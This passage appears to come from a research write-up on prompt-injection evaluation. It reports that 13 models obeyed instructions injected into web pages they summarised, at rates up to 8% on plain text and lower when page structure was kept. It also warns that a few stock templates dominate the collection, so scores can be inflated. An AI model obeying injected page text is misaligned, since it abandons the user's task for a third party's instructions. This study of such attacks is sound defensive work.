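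They then asked 13 models to summarise injected pages. The models obeyed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page's structure was preserved. These are level 3 results with real injections, but the test did not compare models before and after injection training.

Researchers could use the collection for that comparison if they scored each template separately. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one accounts for nearly a quarter. A model that had learned to ignore only a few stock phrases would score very well if every copy counted equally.
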